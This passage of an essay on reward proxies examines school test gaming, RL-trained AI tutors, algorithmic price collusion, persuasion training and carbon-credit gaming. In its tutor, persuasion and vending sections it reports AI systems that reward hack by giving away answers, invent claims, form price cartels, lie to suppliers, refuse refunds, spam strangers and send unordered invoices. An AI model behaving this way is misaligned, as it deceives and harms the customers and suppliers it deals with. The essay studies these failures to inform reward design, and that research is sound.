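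Schools close to earning the higher "Recognized" rating, which required a pass rate of 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent from 1998, showed no gain in test scores. Their lowest-scoring pupils took less maths, got less education and earned less as adults. Deming and colleagues call the losses in education and earnings large, and they have strong but indirect evidence that these schools moved weak pupils into special education so that those pupils' scores would not count.

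Arithmetic may explain part of the difference, because a school that is 5 percentage points short needs fewer exemptions to reach a high target than a low one. Suppose a school has 200 pupils. If the target is 80 per cent and 150 pupils would pass, the school can reach it by helping ten more to pass or by exempting thirteen who would fail. If the target is 40 per cent and 70 would pass, the school can again help ten more to pass, or it can exempt twenty-five who would fail.

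The benefits remain after counting the effects of everything the schools did, including any narrow teaching and any focus on pupils near the pass mark. A target can therefore do good even when some people game it, provided that teaching remains one of the easier ways to meet it. The harm at schools near the higher rating would have been hard to see in the test results, because the schools had removed the pupils who suffered it from the count. The study doesn't settle whether accountability was good for Texas overall, because it compares schools under more and less pressure within the same system.

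### Practice with an AI tutor

An AI tutor can do a pupil's work for them while they are working, which a classroom teacher can rarely do. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects learning at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some with no AI.

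KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without it. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test.

An agent rewarded for practice scores would have learned that either kind of AI help beats none. On the later test, pupils without AI did as well as those with the better kind of AI help and outscored those with the other kind. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, so asking them would not have revealed the mistake. Today's chatbots make fewer errors than the 2023 ones used in the experiment, but that would not remove the problem, because pupils can copy a correct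 answer as easily as a wrong one.

### When a tutor learns to give the answer away

Researchers have since trained tutors by reinforcement learning on how well a student does afterwards. This is usually a simulated student, played by a language model that makes genuine mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded their tutor with

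r = s − λ if a judge rejects the conversation, and r = s otherwise

where s is the share of the student's attempts at the problem that are correct after the conversation, and λ (lambda) is a penalty. The judges are prompts to another language model, which check whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether it was helpful.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away |
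|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty for revealing solutions tripled the rate at which the tutor gave them away. This follows directly from the reward, because the student retakes the same problem with the conversation still in view and can copy the solution. With a penalty of 0.75, a tutor that reveals the solution gets a reward of at most 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would average if the student succeeded three times in ten without seeing it. Student success is then about 11 points lower than after training without the penalty, though much of the drop is presumably due to less copying.

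In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with a tutor for medical students. When they rewarded an early version for correct diagnoses, it learned to reveal the diagnosis early. They switched to a rubric that also scores how well the tutor guides students with questions.

A better test might seem to make the penalty unnecessary. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, gave the simulated student a new problem that needed the same method, and hid everything the tutor had said, so that the student could use only its own notes. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

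gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who solves 40 per cent of such problems before the conversation and 55 per cent after it has a gain of 0.25.

Under this test, giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it did not lower it either, because the simulated student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the answer or copied it into its own notes. Without a penalty, the tutor therefore still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. Macina and colleagues added a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. This cut the rate of giving away the solution to 31 per cent in their smallest model. Their largest model gave it away in 9 per cent of conversations, the same as before training. They trained each variant only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

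The penalty in both projects is a prejudged reward because it depends on a language model's assessment of the conversation. Rewarding the measured outcome alone did not produce good teaching, even after Macina and colleagues designed the test to discourage copying.

Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and ask pupils to work alone, which pays off over many problems. The reward left out this benefit because each training conversation covered a single problem, and by the end of training the tutor had stopped asking for independent work altogether. It did learn to ask pupils to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although the reward did not cover this.

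Some training with simulated students has carried over to people, though a simulated student may not learn as a person does. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor rewarded partly for the quality of the move a simulated student chose after reading its guidance. A tutor could raise that part of the reward by naming the best move, but the reward also scored its accuracy and teaching style. In a human study, the trained tutor did better than one that had only copied examples.

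### A trial with a real exam

The best evidence from real pupils comes from a system with much less freedom. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed the results of 770 pupils. All the pupils had the same chatbot, which was supposed to hold back answers until the pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils worked through a fixed sequence of problems. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels. It estimated how much the pupil had mastered, partly from the number of serious attempts and the quality of their questions to the chatbot. It then chose the sequence it predicted would raise mastery most.

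On a written exam without devices, pupils whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among pupils who already knew some Python. Pupils with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the benefit to extra time and more attempts. They acknowledge that pupils who chose to work longer may have differed in other ways.

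The algorithm had little room to game anything, because teaching assistants had checked every problem and the algorithm could not talk to pupils or give them answers. It was similar to the fitness assistant that picks from ten approved workouts.

The Taipei algorithm also never received the exam result as a reward, so the exam worked as an audit measure. An agent that learned only from the exam would have had only one mark per pupil after five months. A Spanish tutor would have as little data, and its designers would be tempted to add a daily signal, such as practice scores.

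## What happens when profit is the target?

Silver and Sutton list profit as a possible grounded reward. Profit can be measured more accurately than sleep, because a bank balance has no sensor error, and every business already has one. People can falsify accounts, as Wells Fargo's staff did, but when an agent earns an extra $100, its owner is usually $100 richer.

Profit is therefore a good proxy for what the owner wants, but a worse one for what everyone else wants. The value that a business creates for society can be written as

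W = P + C − X

where P is its profit, C is what customers and suppliers gain by dealing with it, and X is the cost to outsiders, such as neighbours who breathe its fumes. Economists call X an externality. Rearranging gives P = W + (X − C), which has the same form as the earlier equation for a score with an error. The error in that equation came from luck, but an agent can increase this one deliberately. Deceiving a customer and fixing prices with a rival both lower C, and dumping waste raises X. If a vending machine's operator refuses to refund a jammed $3 drink, profit is $3 higher, the customer is $3 worse off and the operator has created nothing.

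Researchers have trained pricing algorithms on profit and trained language models to win over an audience. In other experiments, they told language models to make money but did not train them to do so. Only the training experiments test how a reward changes an agent.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Rivals who collude keep prices high together, but each could gain by cheating. Suppose two neighbouring vending machines sell the same drink, which costs their owners $1.50. A hundred people a day buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $2.15, each owner earns $32.50 a day. An owner who drops the price to $2.14 gets every customer and earns $64, a gain of $31.50. If the rival then sells at cost for three days before returning to $2.15, the cheat earns nothing on those days and loses

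32.50 × (γ + γ² + γ³)

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the loss is about $79, so cheating doesn't pay. At γ = 0.5 it is about $28, so it does. The owners never have to speak to each other, as long as each punishes a price cut and then forgives it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this pattern from profit alone. They had Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm estimated the return from every price it could charge, given the prices the firms charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and corrected its estimates using the resulting profit.

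The algorithms could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Their profits typically settled 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level.

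These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that people have doubted real firms would use them, because training is long and costly and competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithms.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. They estimated this rise at 28 per cent in a 2020 working paper. It began about a year after adoption,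 which would fit algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. The researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not confirm that it had learned to collude, or even that it learned from profit.

### Language models trained to win an audience

Unlike a pricing algorithm, which can only choose a number, a language model can mislead people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of twenty characters, who compared two messages and chose one. The models learned to imitate the winning messages and, in one version of the method, to predict the audience's comments. A further model then checked each message against its source, such as the product description.

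The table gives results for the version that learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% and 7.2% |
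| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% and 5.5% |

False or misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was the 188.6 per cent rise that El and Zou highlight for Qwen on social media, but the checker still found no disinformation in about 95 per cent of its posts. Their summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training. Llama gained 5.9 points in the version with comments, where misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent, and 6.3 points in the version without them, where it rose by 5.7 per cent.

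The audience saw only the messages, so the model faced no penalty for false claims. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail the product description never mentioned. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive to people, but not that its false claims were the reason. On social media, Llama became both more persuasive and less deceptive.

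Stronger optimisation has produced a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

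r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability and μ₃ is the probability after the last round. Against a juror who started at 0.1, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smallest model. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they played a house seller, a role they had not trained for.

Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Asking the models to check themselves would not have solved the problem, because the trained versions were worse at recognising what they had made up. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty.

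Results elsewhere are mixed. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimised only to win became more deceptive. Honest strategies could also win, but they had to be adapted to each setting, while deceptive ones transferred easily. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model's deception rate was 21 per cent before training that favoured business goals and 23 to 25 per cent afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. The risk probably depends on how often lies succeed in the training environment and whether the model lies often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

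### Models told to make money

Many current experiments do not train models on profit. Fish and colleagues, for example, only told language models to maximise a firm's long-term profit and let them set prices against each other. The models could not communicate, and the instructions did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. When they added reasoning about avoiding price wars to a model's notes, it charged more, which suggests that reasoning about retaliation helped to keep prices up.

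Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, studies a wider range of conduct. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. The model is told it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, where they can email and trade with each other but are scored separately.

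In July 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five solo runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and other news reports mistakenly give this figure as its result in the arena, where it competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The prices in the worked example come from one of these contests. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 ended one deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. It also became a wholesaler without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed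 its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that competitors had offered it better terms, and it ignored complaints that called for refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) covers six solo runs of each of the three new models and four arena games between them. The table also includes two earlier models for comparison.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
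|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

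In the arena, Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. None of the three colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested but been refused. The new supplier matched that price.

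GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so the task does not require dishonesty. Among the Claude models, though, better conduct has sometimes gone with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deception, but performed worse. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5. The models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show how much honesty reduces earnings.

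A larger analysis suggests that many false statements in the arena are careless. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents in 20 arena simulations with 13 models. They classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65 per cent of those were false claims of fact and about 21 per cent concerned collusion. One of the four researchers works at Andon Labs, so the analysis is not fully independent.

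Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 218 of these emails, and only 33 showed that the model had intended the misconduct, mostly in cases of collusion. Their main judge, a language model, found no such evidence for any of the false claims. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. The summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning, so some of these claims may still have been deliberate. A supplier who believes a false claim loses money whether it was careless or deliberate, and a profit reward would reinforce both kinds as readily.

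### Businesses with real money

In December 2026, Andon Labs moved from a simulated balance to real ones with *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which models think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds.

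All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude's five made 11 sales, for products including letters from Santa and funeral programmes, and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra's sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Astra had concluded that doing nothing would give the highest profit, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so rewarding profit over three days favours an agent that does as little as possible. Twelve sales are too few to show how these models treat customers.

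An outside team ran a similar trial with fewer rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer, 72 hours and instructions to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and made no revenue. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it turned to the payment company Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, and sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its notes, it called this "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an internet forum and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs when it learned what was happening, and cancelled the invoices.

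Bottleneck Labs had earlier tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone for 24 hours with an existing phone app. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model lied, sent spam and lost $447. Bottleneck Labs' trials differ too much from Andon Labs' to confirm Andon Labs' figures, and each model ran only once per trial. They do reproduce the finding that models told only to make money sometimes mistreat the people they deal with, and the people in these trials were real.

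Agents in real deployments have also failed by being too generous to customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month that year. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's real vending agents had made a meaningful profit, partly because they regularly put pleasing customers first. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson later told Fortune (2026) that the office machine was doing so well that he doubted people could do much better. Generous agents and agents that invoice strangers had both been told to make a profit, so the instruction alone does not determine how a model behaves.

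### What an instruction can show about a reward

An instruction to maximise profit does not change the model, which interprets the request alongside everything it learned in training, including whatever it learned about honesty. A profit reward does change the model, by making actions that came before a higher balance more likely. If Andon Labs had been training Opus 5.5 on its balance, the reward from the supplier matching its invented price would have reinforced inventing prices. Training GPT-6 Astra the same way would have reinforced its honest negotiations.

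The vending experiments therefore show that current models can deceive and collude without any training on the task, and that doing so sometimes raises profit. They don't show how quickly training on a profit reward would strengthen either behaviour, so the results of El and Zou and of Wei and colleagues matter even though their models are much weaker. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models misbehave when their earlier training rewarded misbehaviour, and that they find ways to rationalise it. This is a plausible explanation for the differences between models, but the vending results alone can't confirm it because they contain no information about how the models were trained.

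An agent's behavior also depends on how its instructions are worded. Fish and colleagues found that a few innocuous-looking phrases changed how far prices rose, and one set of instructions brought profits close to what a monopolist would earn. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. The model may have been continuing the story that the prompt set up, so the result does not establish that it had a deceptive aim of its own. Different instructions also changed how often it made the trade.

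A simulation can make a model look worse or better than it is. A model that thinks the vending market is a game may bluff as it would in poker, while one that suspects a safety test may behave unusually well. TechFeed reports Petersson's view that nobody has established whether models distinguish a benchmark from reality as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. Andon Labs has responded by building "digital clones", simulations that start from the state of a real business, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The Bottleneck Labs trials are strong evidence that misconduct also happens outside simulations.

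### Do competition, reputation and the law keep profit-seeking honest?

Businesses run by people also pursue profit, and most don't defraud their customers. Defenders of profit as a reward could reply that competitors, reputation and the law already restrain firms and would restrain their AI agents too.

Competition does limit collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that identical language-model agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7 per cent when they had different access to data. Adding competitors also broke up collusion, although pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, summarises the case that pricing algorithms can help customers. They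 may lower rents faster in a downturn, and better forecasts may tempt firms to undercut a cartel. Sol's one-cent price cut, which betrayed its partners, also benefited people buying drinks.

Competition does much less to prevent lying. In El and Zou's experiments, the models learned to mislead by competing, because the audience could compare the messages with each other but not with the facts. A firm whose agent stays honest may then lose customers to one whose agent misleads them.

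Reputation could correct this if the people an agent deceives find out and take their business elsewhere. The agent's horizon must also be long enough to include the profits it would lose as a result. If a supplier discovers a lie after Vending-Bench's year is over, the score does not change. Within the year, Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10 per cent a month, which is consistent with a reputation effect, though the agents may simply have settled into routines. Agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival also had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, a job seeker complained publicly about Grok's spam, but the agent stopped because people switched it off. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that the operators of online marketplaces design reputation penalties for agents,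 instead of relying on developers to make each agent honest.

The law is clearest about agreements. In the United States, competitors who agree to fix prices break the law even if they never carry out the plan, so Sol's email would be damaging evidence if a real company's agent had sent it. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms sent no emails and made no agreement, so it is much less clear what a prosecutor could charge their owners with. Regulators do not accept ignorance as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

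A fine also has to affect the agent's reward to change its behaviour. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a $1 million fine due in three years counts for about $17 now, and less if the agent accounts for the chance of never being caught. The owner would take the fine more seriously and could forbid the conduct, but only after learning of it. Governments can instead tax harm to outsiders as it happens, which moves part of X into P and gives a profit-seeking agent a reason to reduce the harm. This works only for harms that someone measures and taxes.

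## What happens when carbon is the target?

Governments have probably tried harder to measure carbon dioxide than any other external cost. Silver and Sutton suggest its level in the air as a reward for a science agent meant to reduce global warming. Few proxies on their list would be harder to falsify. Climate Change Tracker, a data website, takes its figures from a US government laboratory that samples air around the world. Other countries run their own stations, so a false reading from one site would not match the rest. Moving emissions abroad would not lower the global level either, because the air mixes.

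### Why an agent could not learn from the carbon dioxide level

Scientists give the level in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Raising it by 1 ppm takes about 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon. One tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, so 1 ppm is about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas. An agent that prevents a million tonnes of emissions therefore lowers the reading by

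1,000,000 / 7,800,000,000 ≈ 0.00013 ppm

At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the carbon dioxide level rises and falls by about 6 ppm each year as northern plants grow and decay. That is more than 45,000 times the change that a million tonnes of carbon dioxide would make to the global average. Scientists can subtract this regular cycle, but irregular changes remain. In 2024 the air gained about 8 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it had in 2023, although fossil emissions rose by only about 0.4 billion tonnes.

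Credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which actions earned a reward, is close to hopeless when the reward depends on atmospheric carbon dioxide. Over the past decade, the yearly rise in carbon dioxide has varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 ppm. Averaging over n years reduces that noise to 0.5/√n. An agent that saved a million tonnes every year would need about 60 million years for its effect to reach twice the remaining noise. To reach that threshold in a single year, it would have to save 7.8 billion tonnes, about a fifth of the world's yearly fossil emissions, which Hausfather and Friedlingstein (2025) put at 38.1 billion tonnes in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025*.

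Silver and Sutton partly answer this by proposing that agents build a world model that predicts the effects of their actions. Such an agent would not need to detect the 0.00013 ppm change, since physics already links a tonne of emissions to the CO2 concentration. But it would need to determine whether it had really prevented the tonne. If its model wrongly estimated that a scheme had saved a million tonnes, measurements of the air would not correct the mistake, so the agent would in effect be maximising its own estimate of tonnes saved.

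Designers would need a reward closer to the agent's actions, such as carbon credits, a country's emissions inventory or a laboratory test. Governments have already used all three as targets.

### Factories that made a waste gas in order to destroy it

The Clean Development Mechanism, which countries created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they kept out of the air, or the equivalent in other gases. Richer countries could buy the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. The number of credits was

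credits = baseline − actual emissions

where the baseline estimates what the site would have emitted without the project. Nobody can observe a baseline, and the scheme's largest earners learned to raise theirs.

Chemical plants that make a refrigerant called HCFC-22 also create HFC-23, a waste gas so powerful that the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010) that destroying the gas cost €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that credits could sell for 70 times as much. A plant could therefore spend about €2,000 to destroy a tonne of HFC-23 and sell the credits for up to €140,000. By June 2010, such plants had earned 52 per cent of all CDM credits, according to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23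 Waste Streams"*.

Regulators had foreseen that plants might make extra waste, so they capped the amount of refrigerant that counted. They also capped the waste rate (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant) at 3 per cent or the plant's lowest yearly rate from 2000 to 2004, whichever was lower. Plants then treated the caps as targets, and plant records in Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) show that most ran at or just above their capped waste rate. According to EIA, one plant with a cap of 2.88 per cent ran at 2.90 per cent in 2007 and 2.89 per cent in each of the next three years.

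The clearest evidence comes from a plant that used up its yearly allowance of credits and kept producing for five months. Its waste rate averaged 1.1 per cent over that period, roughly half the rate when it could earn credits. Another plant slowed or stopped production when it reached its limit, then restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. The incentive to produce more waste was large. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant earns about 3.5 million credits at a waste rate of 3 per cent, compared with about 1.3 million at 1.1 per cent.

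A more accurate baseline might not have solved this. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) uses a simple game to show why. Once a plant has made the gas, the plant will probably release it if the regulator refuses to pay, which is worse for the climate than paying. The owner knows this and makes the gas, so the threat to withhold credits is not credible, even if the regulator knows exactly what the plant would have done without the scheme. Calel suggests either making the threat credible or paying for the destruction directly from an international fund.

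Russian plants in a parallel scheme had far less supervision. At one plant, waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent of useful output after crediting began, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The article also reports an estimate that Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives a total of 54 million credits for the four plants involved, so more than half may have been excess.

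The developing-country scheme may have done better than its reputation suggests. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated that about 14 per cent of the credits at twelve plants did not represent real emission cuts. But the plants also destroyed a nearly equal amount of gas for which they earned no credits, because it exceeded their baselines. The result depends heavily on how fast emissions would otherwise have grown. In the scenarios that allow for gaming, the net effect ranges from 147 million tonnes of extra emissions to a saving of 503 million tonnes.

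Regulators tightened the rules. In 2011 the UN panel proposed crediting a waste rate of only 1 per cent, or 1.2 per cent if a plant also destroyed gas from production lines outside the scheme. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* describes how plants might game this too. A plant with a large credited line could gain 702,000 credits from the higher rate, but only if it destroyed at least that many tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from its other lines. If its only other line made 2,000 tonnes of refrigerant at a 2 per cent waste rate, it could destroy only 468,000 tonnes. Raising that line's waste rate to 3 per cent would bring the total to exactly 702,000. The panel therefore added a minimum size for the other lines. EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* reports that the UN board then cut the credits by two-thirds. The European Union banned them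 from its carbon market from 2013 under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*.

### Forests that nobody was about to cut down

A forest project earns credits for trees that would otherwise have disappeared. Under the older rules, developers usually predicted the losses from a reference area of similar land, and they had some freedom to choose that area. They could sell more credits if they predicted more deforestation.

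In 2023, Thales West and colleagues published a study of 26 forest carbon projects in six countries. They compared deforestation in each project with actual deforestation on similar unprotected land after the project began, rather than with a forecast. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough data, developers expected about 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million, or 6 per cent, matched real carbon savings.

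Edward Mitchard and others objected that the comparison areas were poor matches and the satellite data too inaccurate. A more favourable 2022 study of 40 projects, by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, found 47 per cent less deforestation than on matched land in the projects' first five years. But a project can reduce deforestation and still sell credits for much more than it prevented. In 2024, Benedict Probst and colleagues combined studies of many kinds of carbon project and estimated that 25 per cent of credits for avoided deforestation represented real emission cuts, compared with 68 per cent for HFC-23. West was one of the researchers, and the forest figure rests partly on his earlier work, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

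A meter can measure how much HFC-23 goes into an incinerator, so only the baseline is doubtful. For forest projects, satellites can detect which trees fell, but no instrument can measure which trees would have fallen without the project. In 2023, Verra, the largest registry of forest credits, stopped letting developers choose the reference area used to set the baseline, which had been an easy way to inflate credits. It now derives baselines from deforestation across a whole region and the risk to each part of it, but these baselines are still forecasts.

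### Cars that did well in the laboratory

In an official test of a car's carbon dioxide emissions, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measures the exhaust, so no forecast is needed. In the European Union, manufacturers pay fines if the average result for their new cars is too high.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, has compared these results with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. On the road, new cars emitted about 8 per cent more than their official figure in 2001 and 39 per cent more in 2017. Over that period, the official average fell 30 per cent, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adjusted for the gap, it fell only 10 per cent, from about 184 to 165.

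Much of this was legal. Test rules left room for manufacturers to overinflate tyres, tape over gaps in the bodywork and choose favourable temperatures. Manufacturers also adopted technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road. For example, systems that switch the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel in the test because it included long stationary periods.

In 2017, a more realistic test began to replace the old one. The Council found a gap of about 8 per cent in 2018, but it had grown to 14 per cent by 2022. New cars now carry meters that record their fuel use, which regulators can use to check the official figures. In the first large set of readings, which the European Commission published in 2024, petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely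 because the official calculation assumed that drivers would charge them much more often than they do.

### Hard to game or easy to learn from

A measure that responds to one factory or one car has to exclude everything else that affects the climate. Someone must then account for what it excludes by estimating a baseline or choosing test conditions to represent ordinary driving. The factories, forest developers and car makers all profited from those choices. The global carbon dioxide level needs no baseline and covers every source, but a single agent's contribution is too small to detect in it.

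Generally, the more a measure adds together, the harder it is to improve by shifting harm elsewhere, but the longer an agent takes to learn from it. A language tutor faces the same choice between one exam mark after five months and daily practice scores. With carbon, even a long wait doesn't help, because the measure is noisy as well as delayed.

Some measures avoid this trade-off. A proof checker gives AlphaProof an exact verdict on each proof. Air measurements also work much better for HFC-23 than for carbon dioxide, because HFC-23 comes mainly from a few chemical plants and has almost no natural sources.

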